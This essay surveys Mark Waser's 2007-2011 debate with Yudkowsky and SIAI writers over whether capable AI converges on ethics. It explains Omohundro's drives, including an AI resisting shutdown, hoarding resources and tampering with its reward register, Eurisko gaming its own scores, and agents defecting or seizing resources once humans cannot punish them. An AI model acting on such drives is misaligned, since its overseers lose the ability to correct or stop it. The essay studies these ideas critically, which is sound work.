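# Mark Waser's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute community over Friendly AI

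## Who was arguing, and what Friendly AI meant

Between about 2007 and 2011, the software architect Mark Waser argued with writers around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) over how to make an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe once it surpasses the people who built it. An AGI is a machine that can pursue goals across a wide range of tasks and settings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's co-founder and main theorist, held that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless its builders designed its goals with great care. He called a machine designed this way Friendly AI. Waser held that capable agents with many goals settle on cooperation and ethics anyway, and that this tendency is a better foundation for safety than a special goal system.

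Waser had training in AI as well as a career in software, and he was interested in how to build ethics into a machine's architecture. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, which he wrote later at the Digital Wisdom Institute, he asked how human-like a machine's self should be and whether safety requires moral emotions that the machine, like a person, cannot rewrite. Unlike people who thought the danger imaginary, he allowed that a self without a good blueprint "could conceivably pose an existential risk for humanity".

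The debate took place on two mailing lists and a blog. Yudkowsky's circle had formed on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a list about superintelligent AI and other extreme prospects. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the name SIAI later took) dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000 and SIAI's founding to 27 July. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member describes SL4 as an offshoot of an older futurist list called Extropians and remembers that whether AGI would be safe by default was an important topic from the start, so Waser was reopening an old question. He also argued on the AGI list, which was for people designing general AI.

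The blog LessWrong came out of Yudkowsky's disappointment with SL4. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach people there to use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), withdrew to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. According to the EA Forum, he founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and seeded it with his earlier posts from the group blog Overcoming Bias, arranged in sequences. So when Waser posted on LessWrong, he was addressing people who shared a reading list written mostly by Yudkowsky.

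### A goal architecture

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. This has to hold for any system that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far it develops beyond that point. The definition excludes safeguards that rely on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because neither condition will last. Builders also should not assume that anyone can restrain the AI by force.

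Yudkowsky explained this kind of caution with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will turn up, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted the engineer's caution, so he assumed an AI that rewrites its own architecture, goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and has advanced nanotechnology. Besides providing a safety margin, this assumption matched his view that a very fast rise was the most likely outcome. Much of the later dispute with Waser depends on these assumptions, and a reader who expects a slow rise among many competing machines will find Waser's side easier to believe.

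Yudkowsky divided the engineering problem into content (which decision is the friendly one), acquisition (how the AI learns to make such decisions) and structure (what makes the AI want to learn this). Only structure is unique to Friendly AI. Programmers will almost certainly get some of the content wrong, and an AI that wants to be Friendly can find and repair their mistakes, whereas one that only obeys a list will carry them out. This is why he said the field "does not consist of drawing up endless lists of proscriptions".

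Much of the document is an argument against attributing human motives to machines. Yudkowsky argued that humans have goals centred on themselves because natural selection works mainly on individuals, and that an AI would have no such goals unless somebody put them there. He thought this was good news, because the builder of a Friendly AI would not have to suppress any selfishness in it. But the same reasoning implies that an AI would lack human virtues such as loyalty, as well as vices such as resentment, unless somebody built them in.

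### What the AI should want

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an aim for a Friendly AI, but he began by playing down its importance. He separated choosing something good for the AI to do from two technical problems: keeping its goal system stable while it modifies itself, and designing a goal framework that does not wipe out humanity by accident. He considered designing the framework the hard part. An AI trained to make humans smile may end up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI rewarded through a button that pleased users press may fill the same space with ever larger records of its total reward. He argued that until someone solves the technical problems, the designer's good intentions have no bearing on the outcome, and he thought debates about those intentions were "easy, fun, and distracting".

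Waser in effect denies that the jobs are separate in this way. If capable agents tend to become ethical on their own, self-modification helps, and nobody needs to keep a goal fixed through it.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his decision, but Yudkowsky said that Fred's *volition* was for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. CEV applies this correction to all of humanity, and corrects for much more than missing facts. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky included the last condition because people form their wishes in company, so predicting what someone would become alone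 in a padded cell is no guide to what they would want.

The condition about wished-for selves matters most morally. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he acts from hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky would then leave the murder out of Fred's volition, though he admits that this is a longer stretch than in the diamond example.

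"Coherent" means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong disagreement on the other side. It is not a majority vote. A mild and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. Three things weaken an extrapolated wish:

- *spread*, when the prediction of what someone would want is too uncertain or random;
- *muddle*, when the wish contradicts itself, as with a person who would resent having a banana and also resent not having one;
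- *distance*, when the present-day person would find the extrapolated wish hard or impossible to understand.

Yudkowsky also made it easier for humanity's wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's far-future selves value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive can follow, that may justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not pushing cheesecake on people. If the wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

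Yudkowsky gave three reasons for preferring CEV to a short list of good rules, and they matter because Waser would later claim that CEV itself reduces to three points. First, Yudkowsky argued that moral rules work on people because people already share an emotional psychology that fills in what the rules leave out, and an AI built from scratch has none of it. Second, even if ten commandments did carry over ten human drives, human psychology has hundreds. An AI that respected only those ten would disregard all the others, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Third, he complained that everyone with a short list of great moral principles failed to ask what would happen if the list was wrong, although an AI with a fixed goal will resist anyone who tries to change it. CEV was supposed to contain its own way out. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having CEV run the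 world, the system would replace itself or shut down.

The case against overly simple lists of rules seems to me strongest when the rules substitute for human values, and weaker when a rule tells an agent to leave other agents' goals alone, whatever those goals are.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a short list meant to represent everything people value, but weaker against a rule requiring an agent to respect other agents' goals, whatever they are, because such a rule does not list those goals.

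Yudkowsky presented CEV as unfinished. He declared parts of the essay obsolete in the essay itself and said he might scrap the idea in 2005. He also left room for a universal morality. If some chain of moral reasoning would persuade any human who heard it with an open mind, he thought extrapolation would find it, though he doubted that such a chain exists.

### Whether intelligence brings ethics with it

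SIAI writers usually described an agent's goals with a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent pursues its goals by trying to maximise the score. The standard illustration is the *paperclip maximizer*, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* entry traces it to a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose internal processes had settled on an arbitrary goal that nobody gave it, though many readers thought the story was about a factory machine given a careless instruction.

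The general claim behind the example is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named this the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*, later than the exchanges with Waser. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and the thesis depends heavily on that definition. Bostrom borrowed a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational in some richer sense, but he can still plan very well. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might be excellent at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

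SIAI writers already held this view but had no particular name for it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a post of June 2008, Yudkowsky asked his readers to consider every mind that a trillion bits could specify. A claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. For any physical system that accepts an argument, one could build another that rejects it, so whether an argument compels depends on the mind that hears it. He thought it an especially bad error to believe in a great moral principle that nobody needs to program because any AI must reach it. He named other people who had made this error, but not Waser, and listed himself, as of 1996, as an example of a gentler version. Waser's view resembled one that Yudkowsky had given up, which may explain some of the impatience Waser met.

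What can be called the convergence claim is that, contrary to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, sufficiently capable agents tend toward cooperation and ethics whatever goals they start with. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's thesis, Stuart Armstrong cited a 2008 paper by Waser for a slightly weaker version, in which certain moralities are attractors that any AI will approach if it starts under some mild constraints.

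The two claims conflict less directly than either side tended to assume. Armstrong defended only the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and said he would not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. The attractor claim is about development, so a paperclip maximizer could be possible even if minds rarely turn into one. Counting possible minds does not settle the matter, because engineers do not pick minds at random. But a single such machine would be enough to justify SIAI's worry if it got far enough ahead, so Waser needs his mild constraints to hold in whichever machine does.

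### Whether cooperation can keep a superhuman agent safe

Years before Waser raised the point, Yudkowsky had granted that even an agent with no ethics may have reason to cooperate. He wrote in 2001 that among approximate equals, alliance is useful to nearly everyone, including an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake and one that wants to exterminate humanity. Any of them, he argued, will discover reciprocity for itself if it is intelligent enough. Cooperation of this kind serves almost any goal, as do self-preservation and resource-gathering, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described in 2008 as basic drives.

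Yudkowsky expected an AI's instrumental motive to cooperate to hold while AIs remained near human ability and took part in human commerce, and to lapse once an AI had the physical power to do without people. He argued that reciprocity does not produce friendship that persists when it no longer benefits the AI. Programmers would have to build that in, and he saw no reason why doing so should be easier than building in unconditional Friendliness. He also worried about a milder outcome, in which an AI meets its obligation to humanity by leaving it 1 percent of the galaxy and taking the rest. Armstrong later made the underlying point in a footnote, writing that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once this no longer served its purpose.

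All of this assumes an agent strong enough to have no peers, now or later, and with goals that other agents cannot help it achieve. Waser disputed both this assumption and the conclusion. The exchanges that followed centered on whether intelligence brings ethics with it and whether cooperation can keep a superhuman agent safe when it could take what it wants.

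## The mailing-list arguments of 2007 and 2008

On the AGI list, Waser based his case for friendliness on *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which Omohundro meant as a warning. Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do great harm, because nearly any goal gives a capable system the same intermediate aims. He called these aims *drives*, meaning tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them. He put the paper online on 30 November 2007 and presented it the following March at a workshop after the first AGI conference, in Memphis.

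### Omohundro's drives

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of that presentation, Omohundro used the example of a robot built only to play chess. He considered any system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on neural nets or theorem provers.

Such a robot gains a great deal by improving its own software, since a better algorithm helps in every later game. It also runs a large risk, because even a slight change to its goal will spoil everything it does afterwards, judged by its present goal. Omohundro therefore expected it to study itself closely and spell out its goals before changing anything. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. If programmers lock the machine's code, the lock is one more obstacle for it to work around. If they give it a revulsion against altering itself, it can build a second program to run the altered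 computation.

The argument for the drive towards rationality comes from economics. According to the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro presented it, an agent has to act as if it multiplied the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, added up the results for each action, and chose the action with the highest total. Otherwise it can lose resources and get nothing for them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. Markets and natural selection tend to remove such flaws only when a rival is already exploiting them, but a machine that can inspect its own design can also look for flaws that no rival has exploited yet.

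It will also protect its utility function. If somebody tampers with a book-loving agent's function, the agent may end up burning books, which is terrible by its current standards. If the designers define the chess robot's utility as the number in an internal register that counts its wins, the robot can stop playing and simply raise the number. Waser later cited a similar case in Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented and scored its own rules of thumb. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program found something valuable. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had to stop the program from changing a small part of its code. To avoid this problem, Omohundro proposed defining utility by what should happen in the world, but he did not explain in the talk how to do that for anything harder than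 chess.

The last two drives are the ones that hurt people. The robot will resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. It will also seek more matter, energy, space and time, which help with almost any goal, and it has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and concluded that designers must build in human values from the start.

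### Friendliness as a skill among other agents

Waser accepted the drives but drew nearly the opposite lesson from them. He explained his reasoning on the AGI list in an exchange with Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AGI designer who was not an ally of SIAI.

Waser began by narrowing Omohundro's first claim to say that AIs that optimise will want to improve themselves to get better at achieving goals, which he admitted is close to a tautology. He then asked what such a system should do if it is told to get better at achieving an arbitrary set of goals that somebody will specify later. It cannot train for any particular task, so it has to get better at reaching goals in general. Waser called this ability intelligence in an agent acting alone and friendliness, "the multi-player version of intelligence", in an agent among others.

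The idea has some force, because an agent that does not know what it will need tomorrow has a reason to stay on good terms with anyone who might supply it. But Omohundro's chess robot knows exactly what it will want tomorrow, and by his third drive it will work to keep that goal unchanged. Waser could reply that even a fixed goal creates unforeseeable subgoals, and that other agents may be useful for those. That is true, but it gives the robot a reason to value other agents only for what they can do for its chess.

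A worse problem with the definition is that the ability to get what one wants among other agents includes bluffing, threats and theft as well as persuasion and fair dealing. A skilled con artist has a lot of this ability. Waser needed a further premise, that friendly methods beat unfriendly ones over the long run, which follows from neither the drives nor the definition.

### Loosemore's objection

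Loosemore doubted that the drives follow at all, and he had held the underlying view for some years. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, posted on SL4, Loosemore (2005) described a *seed AI*, a machine that improves itself from a modest start, as an intelligence with an underlying motivational system that determines what it feels compelled to do. Its default motive would be curiosity, without which it "just lies in the crib and dribbles". The system is called a motivational/emotional system in another SL4 thread, *Loosemore's Proposal*, and MES in the exchange with Waser.

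Loosemore contrasted an MES with a *goal stack*, in which the machine's goals are explicit statements in its own formal language. He found it plausible that a goal stack could work for an instruction such as putting a red pyramid on a green block, but he argued that a machine could interpret "Improve thyself" in any number of ways, so nobody could deduce what it would do. He pointed out that no one had ever built a general intelligence this way. In an MES, self-improvement would be a mild tendency, as it is in most people, and would exist only because the designers had put it there. So he thought Omohundro had assumed a goal stack without noticing, and that Omohundro's deductions barely applied to any other kind of machine.

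Waser replied that the instruction is vague only because Loosemore had left out any test of success, and that his own longer version has one. He also denied that an MES escapes the argument. If the machine has urges *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, with strengths *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, then it has a utility function:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

An optimising machine will work out this function from its own behaviour and pursue it more sharply.

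Summing the urges is less automatic than Waser made it sound. It works if each urge scores outcomes consistently and the strengths stay fixed, or shift only with things that can count as part of the outcome, such as the agent's hunger. But the urges may instead take turns in a way that sends the agent round in circles, like the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, and then the sum fails. The expected utility theorem shows that such an agent wastes resources, not that it is impossible to build, and people are arguably agents of this kind. Waser in effect conceded the point when he wrote that Loosemore had made him notice Omohundro's hidden assumption that the system optimises, which Waser then added to his own premises.

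Waser also conceded, more awkwardly for his case, that Loosemore's design as it stood had no mechanism for making the whole system more efficient. He thought this made it safer, because such a mechanism could be a single point of failure for friendliness. He expected the mechanism to appear anyway, since evolution would favour it and so would any owner who wanted a machine that improves itself. He may well have been right about that, but without the mechanism, his argument for friendliness did not yet apply to the machine he considered safer.

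They also disagreed about whether an agent must protect its present goals. Loosemore offered himself as a counterexample. He was heterosexual and had no wish to change, but he knew that he might one day be able to rewire himself, and that he would be happy afterwards and it would do no harm. He could imagine trying it as an experiment, which he thought a goal-stack machine could not do. Waser answered that not wanting something is different from having a goal to avoid it. He argued that a weak preference can be outweighed by a stronger goal, such as curiosity or happiness, and that a goal stack with weights can represent this.

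This is a good answer to Loosemore, but it creates a problem for Waser's own theory. In his account, an agent keeps its highest goals and gives up lesser ones that conflict with them. He derived friendliness as a lesser goal, a means to whatever the agent wants most. He described self-improvement as a winning strategy whenever it does not directly conflict with a goal, and the same condition has to apply to friendliness.

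At one point Waser filled the gap in his argument with a moral judgement. Loosemore asked about a machine that decides to enjoy life and stop becoming more rational. Waser said that society should allow this as long as the machine does not interfere with the goals of others. This rule is attractive, and Yudkowsky's case against short lists is weakest against a similar rule about leaving other agents' goals alone. But Waser's argument from the drives was supposed to show what capable agents will do, not what a society ought to permit.

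### What stops a defector

Waser knew that he needed a reason for agents not to defect, which in game theory means gaining at the expense of others who cooperate. On 26 May 2008 he discussed the uses of economics with a list member he addressed as Josh. Waser distrusted extrapolations from game theory and preferred research on how humans and other primates behave. Josh replied that people act more rationally in economic settings than elsewhere, and that AIs could be more rational still, so classical economics should describe the future better than the present.

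Waser then wrote that the question was how to make all the players nicer and prevent defection, "because being the single bad guy is a winning strategy", while a world with many bad guys is horrible for everyone. Josh answered that the solution was intelligence, which lets people identify the bad guys and be nasty only to them. He thought that finding robust and efficient ways to do this is the basis of human society.

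Suppose that defecting brings a gain *G*, that the others identify a defector with probability *p*, and that an identified defector loses *L* through punishment or exclusion. Defection stops being worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. Smarter victims raise *p*, as Josh said, but a smarter defector lowers it by hiding better and may also find larger gains. *L* depends on how much the defector needs the others, which is more a matter of power than of intelligence. So if every agent gets smarter at the same rate, defection could become more or less worthwhile, and if one agent gets smarter much faster than the rest, defection will probably become more worthwhile for that agent.

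Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent would rather leave it to somebody else. Omohundro had mentioned a solution, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may benefit from giving itself a real desire for retribution, one it will act on even at a loss, and letting its opponents see this so that its threat is credible. This was one of the few cases in which Omohundro thought an agent would choose to change its own utility function. It gives Josh's enforcers a motive to punish, but an extortionist could use the same method equally well.

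Josh also argued that evolution has a better moral record than people think. He said that in simple computer simulations it passes through phases of improving moral character. People notice lions hunting zebras, he argued, but overlook the genes that had to cooperate to make a lion or a zebra. He quoted a comparison by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler between ecosystems, where predation connects species, and economies, where trade spans the globe. If predation were as basic to markets as it is to nature, car dealers would get their stock by armed assault on the factories in Detroit.

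The comparison shows that large, stable systems of selfish agents can run mostly on exchange, but it is weaker as a forecast. Cooperation among a lion's genes does not protect zebras from the lion. Car dealers refrain from raiding Detroit partly because there are police, and SIAI worried about an agent that the police could not stop.

### Ethics as an attractor

In November 2008 Waser continued the argument at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Arlington, Virginia. *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (Waser, 2008) proposed a foundation for ethics that is an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour. He called intelligent machines a risk to human freedom and existence unless people take adequate precautions, and wrote that people would have to teach the machines how to be nice and why they should be.

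The paper was partly a reply to Omohundro's argument that AIs could behave like sociopaths. Waser later wrote that he had offered humans as an existence proof for the contrary view. He argued that any agent with enough foresight will see that ignoring other people's interests works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

Within a week of the symposium, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had co-edited the proceedings containing Omohundro's paper, published a friendly but damaging critique of the idea on his blog. In *Ethics as an Attractor*, Goertzel (2008) thought Waser had not defined ethics precisely, so he defined an ethics as a code that an agent is free to adopt or not, and that leads it to do things for the benefit of others which, by its own reckoning, it would not do otherwise. An agent that keeps its promises only because it has calculated that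 honesty benefits it would do the same without any code, so by Goertzel's definition it is not being ethical. Most of what Waser derived from the drives is cooperation of this sort.

Goertzel thought a society that *almost* has ethics would plausibly develop it if its members are intelligent, flexible and roughly equal in ability. He added that there may be other attractors, so a society need not end up at this one. He saw no reason to expect a society to develop ethics if its members' abilities are very unequal. Human underclasses can revolt because their members are about as capable as their rulers, but AIs may differ in architecture and computing resources. Between two groups of very different ability, he thought it more likely that each group would behave ethically towards its own members and the stronger would exploit the weaker.

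Waser answered in the comments with the example of slavery, which he said ended because it was less profitable in the long run than ethical cooperation, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel correctly replied that slaves never had drastically lower intrinsic ability, whatever racists believed, so the case does not test his claim. Waser's history is also open to dispute, and even if one accepts it, slavery lasted for thousands of years before its lower profitability ended it.

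Goertzel's second idea is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's drives. Children learn ethics mostly by imitation and correction, so he suggested that much of it becomes unconscious habit, which people cannot easily inspect or reason away. Omohundro's machine can inspect everything, and has an incentive to remove whatever does not serve its goals. Waser later came to a view similar to Goertzel's. In 2014 he still believed that sociability would eventually be the stronger drive, but he wrote that moral sense, not rationality, holds humans in check, and that a badly designed intelligence could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem". By then he wanted designers to build in emotions that can overrule calculation, rather than expecting an optimiser to become friendly by itself.

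### What the SIAI side argued

Waser does not appear to have posted on SL4, and Yudkowsky does not seem to have replied to him on either list. SIAI's allies had standard answers to arguments like his, and these had appeared on the lists before Waser made his case.

One argument concerned the limits of reasoning. In August 2006 an SL4 member suggested that perfect reasoners might all reach the same conclusions, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a useless goal. Anissimov (2006), in *What would an AGI be interested in?*, replied that Bayesian reasoning can settle questions of fact but not questions of value, such as whether chocolate ice cream is good. A goal may be "useless to you, important to it". This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that reason dictates final goals, but it mostly does not apply to Waser, who accepted that agents could have any final goals and argued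 about the means.

Anissimov also held that nobody can predict what AGIs in general will do, because the range of possible minds is too large. That objection would count equally against Waser's position and Omohundro's prediction that almost all AGIs will have certain drives. Waser later noticed the tension and sided with Omohundro, adding that the range of *stable* minds is probably much smaller than Yudkowsky supposed.

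Yudkowsky was answering other critics by email, with copies to the AGI list. Bill Hibbard had proposed machines with a built-in ability to recognise human happiness, and he objected that a superintelligence would never mistake tiny pictures of smiling faces for the real thing. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that nobody hands the AI its code to check and return if it is wrong, because "the AI *is* the code". The outcome looks stupid only when judged by what the programmers intended. Waser avoids Hibbard's mistake because his argument relies on the machine seeing its own interests rather than its makers' intentions. Yudkowsky also said that he preferred to criticise journal articles, because people do not hold a thirty-minute email to the standard of a publication. That may help explain why arguments on the lists left so little trace in SIAI's published work.

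Eight years later the same organisation, by then called MIRI, published a reply that does name Waser. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) credited him with the view that almost any agent will pursue cooperation and trade, and built a mathematical model to find out when this holds. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step a single agent chooses an action in every region and allocates resources to it, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region, and it picks the best strategy that its resources allow. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility. For example, a paperclip maximizer might be indifferent to a region full of people, except for any metal there.

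Benson-Tilsen and Soares then defined a *cheap lunch* as a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces new ones, as solar panels do when they generate more energy than went into making them. Suppose the agent is leaving alone a region it is indifferent to, and could have a cheap lunch there using resources its other plans do not need. They proved that taking the lunch never lowers the agent's utility, and raises it if the new resources make a better plan possible elsewhere. The agent will trade with the inhabitants only while trade brings in more than seizure would.

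The proof is simple, as its authors said, and it exposes the weak step in Waser's argument. Cooperation is useful for almost any goal, but so is taking things, and an agent that cares about neither for its own sake will compare the returns. The model is less decisive about which return is higher, because events in a region can destroy only the resources that the agent has allocated to that region. The villagers in Waser's example can break whatever the agent brings into the village, but they can't attack what it holds elsewhere. Waser was counting on that kind of retaliation, and to include it the model would need regions that can attack one another and inhabitants who plan.

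## Intelligence, wisdom and the agent that need not bargain

In late 2010 Waser took the argument to LessWrong with a short post, *Intelligence vs. Wisdom*. LessWrong users were also discussing Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010) around that time, which attacked SIAI's view that humans would probably not survive an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design. On the AGI list, Waser had treated friendliness as a form of intelligence. In his post, he distinguished intelligence from wisdom, the quality he thought would make an agent safe.

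### A missing word

Waser started from a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, they described intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Waser thought a word was missing before "goals", and that the choice of word distinguishes three abilities:

- *intelligence* achieves specified goals, which are few, fixed in advance and not open to reinterpretation;
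- *consciousness* achieves personal goals, which are slightly more numerous and less exact, and which the agent regards as its property and may change;
- *wisdom* achieves maximal goals, which are as numerous and diverse as the agent can imagine, and which it does not regard as its property.

He gave most of this detail in the comments, after readers complained that they could not tell what the adjectives meant. He considered the first two kinds of agent dangerous because their few goals may conflict with other people's, whereas a wise agent "tries to achieve all goals, including yours".

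Waser illustrated the difference between intelligence and wisdom with the brilliant person who smokes and the smartest person you know who can't work out how to be happy. He wrote that intelligence serves the goals people are conscious of, while wisdom serves the ones they have overlooked. But these examples concern a person's own interests, and a smoker can become wiser by quitting without becoming kinder to anyone else. Waser's definition moved from an agent's own neglected goals to everybody's goals, and its ethical content comes entirely from that step. A blog post from the previous year, *If intelligence is about achieving complex goals -- what is wisdom?* (2009), took the same step more openly. It defined wisdom partly as a focus on longer-term goals and on goals that extend beyond the self to other minds, which is plainly a view about what goals to have.

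Waser then used the definition to criticize SIAI, which, as far as he had seen, always assumed a design with one top-level goal. He argued that such a machine would have very little wisdom unless that goal happened to include achieving as many goals as possible. The paperclip maximizer is an extreme case, since it can achieve at most one goal and has to turn itself into paperclips to complete it. He wrote that humans generally have a single final goal only when they risk their lives to save someone or something, or when they are *wireheading* (directly stimulating their own sense of reward).

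The exception for a goal that includes other goals covers much of what SIAI proposed. CEV is a single goal, but it consists of whatever the extrapolated wishes of billions of people agree on. The number of top-level goals in a design is therefore a poor guide to how many people's goals the machine will serve.

### Indifferent, not short-sighted

Waser's post describes a second nightmare, an agent that puts a personal goal above all the goals of humanity. He thought this was a bad bargain because the agent gives up a positive-sum game "of potentially infinite length and value", in which all the players can benefit, for a modest short-term gain. He wrote that a wise agent won't do this.

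The objection in the comments was that such an agent is not short-sighted. It may know that billions of humans have goals, and that it will have nothing left to achieve once it has filled the universe with its favourite thing, but not care about either. If a paperclip maximizer is smart enough to get what it wants without compromising with anyone, it makes no mistake by its own standards when it does so.

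Waser replied that he had dealt with the paperclip maximizer two paragraphs earlier, and that his argument about positive-sum games was only about the other nightmare scenario. He agreed that the argument does not work on an agent with a single goal, and he denied having called such an agent stupid. The wording of the post supports him on this. But he also claimed that a single-goal agent does not care about the long term, and that an agent cares more about it the more goals it has. A commenter answered with a variant of the maximizer that wants one paperclip to last as long as physics allows. This agent has one goal and plans further ahead than any human. An agent with a hundred goals, all for this afternoon, would not plan beyond today. How far ahead an agent plans therefore depends on what its goals are about, not on how many it has.

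Having several goals can still restrain an agent in another way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power may be useful for many goals without agents being willing to pursue it regardless of what they must give up. Someone with many uses for money may refuse to rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because they also value other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad argues that predicting catastrophe requires a much stronger premise than the usefulness of power, namely that agents will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

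This is a better argument than Waser's, but it is not enough to establish his conclusion. The goals that prevent the robbery are goals about other people. An unscrupulous person with forty expensive hobbies has more reason to rob the bank than an unscrupulous person with one. Having more goals does raise the chance that at least one favours people. If each goal independently had a 1 percent chance of giving the agent a reason to keep humans around, a hundred goals would include at least one such reason about 63 percent of the time. That reason would then have to outweigh all the agent's reasons to use humans' space and energy for its other goals.

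### Counting clouds

One commenter wrote that "counting goals looks like counting clouds", and that from one point of view there is only a single goal, utility. Waser replied that by "maximal" he meant "both largest in number and most diverse in equal measure", and that he was fully aware of the difficulty. But he did not solve it. An agent that has to choose between two plans needs a way to count goals, and eating lunch could count as one goal or as thirty, one for each mouthful.

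Waser could not easily reject the point about utility, because he had told Loosemore two years earlier that a machine with many weighted urges has one utility function, which adds them up. If so, anyone can redescribe an agent with many goals as an agent with one, and SIAI's design and a wise one must differ in what their goals are.

Waser's rule for choosing among goals was that a wise agent prefers goals that make it possible to fulfil still more goals, and is biased against those that limit the creation or fulfilment of others. This rule handles murder well enough, because the victim's goals would all fail. But an agent that wants as many fulfilled goals as possible also has a reason to create new goals to fulfil. In what the commenter framed as theological fiction, one commenter imagined a Wisdom that splits itself into many fragments with different goals, lets them breed, and occasionally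 edits out the parts that go wrong. The commenter doubted that Waser had this in mind, but Waser replied that it was "pretty close".

The commenter then described an AI that creates a new race of humans and gives them excellent lives. It lets existing people stay and does not use them as raw material, but it judges them unfit to take part in the paradise. The commenter asked whether this would be a success or a failure, and one reply called it good. It might well be good by Waser's measure, because new people with easily satisfied goals could add more to the count of satisfied goals than the present population, whose goals often conflict and take many resources to satisfy.

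The example also bears on the complaint that Waser had only defined "wisdom" to mean the quality of safe AGI. He answered that he had defined it as having maximal goals, which is very different from what people usually mean by safe AGI. The two do differ, but that weakens his case, because an agent could be as wise as possible in his sense and still leave everyone now alive out of the future. He also had no answer to the rest of the complaint, that the post gave no idea how to build such an agent.

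Another commenter preferred to call wisdom intelligence, since sacrificing long-term goals to short-term ones is not very intelligent. Waser disagreed. He said that a paperclip maximizer is certainly intelligent by most definitions, and that redefining the word would remove a distinction that might help people avoid the most dangerous kind of machine. Others who hoped for benevolent machines were less careful about this distinction. On 31 October 2010, Cannon (2010) asked in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* whether a machine that destroys the conditions for pursuing its own goal, or that cannot adjust its goals, is really a superintelligence, though such a machine could do the same damage whatever it is called.

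### When removing the other player pays

Cannon was responding to a talk by Joshua Fox, who had made the point about power more generally than the LessWrong commenters did. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) argued that greater intelligence does not by itself make an agent more benevolent. As Cannon reports the talk, Fox said that when an agent is benevolent only as a means to other ends, its benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward it, and that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. Fox's example was how humans treat horses. Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. However, horses still have no way to punish humans, and the movement consists of people who care about animals.

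A repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard model of cooperation among self-interested agents, can test Waser's claim about the endless game. In each round two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they receive these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

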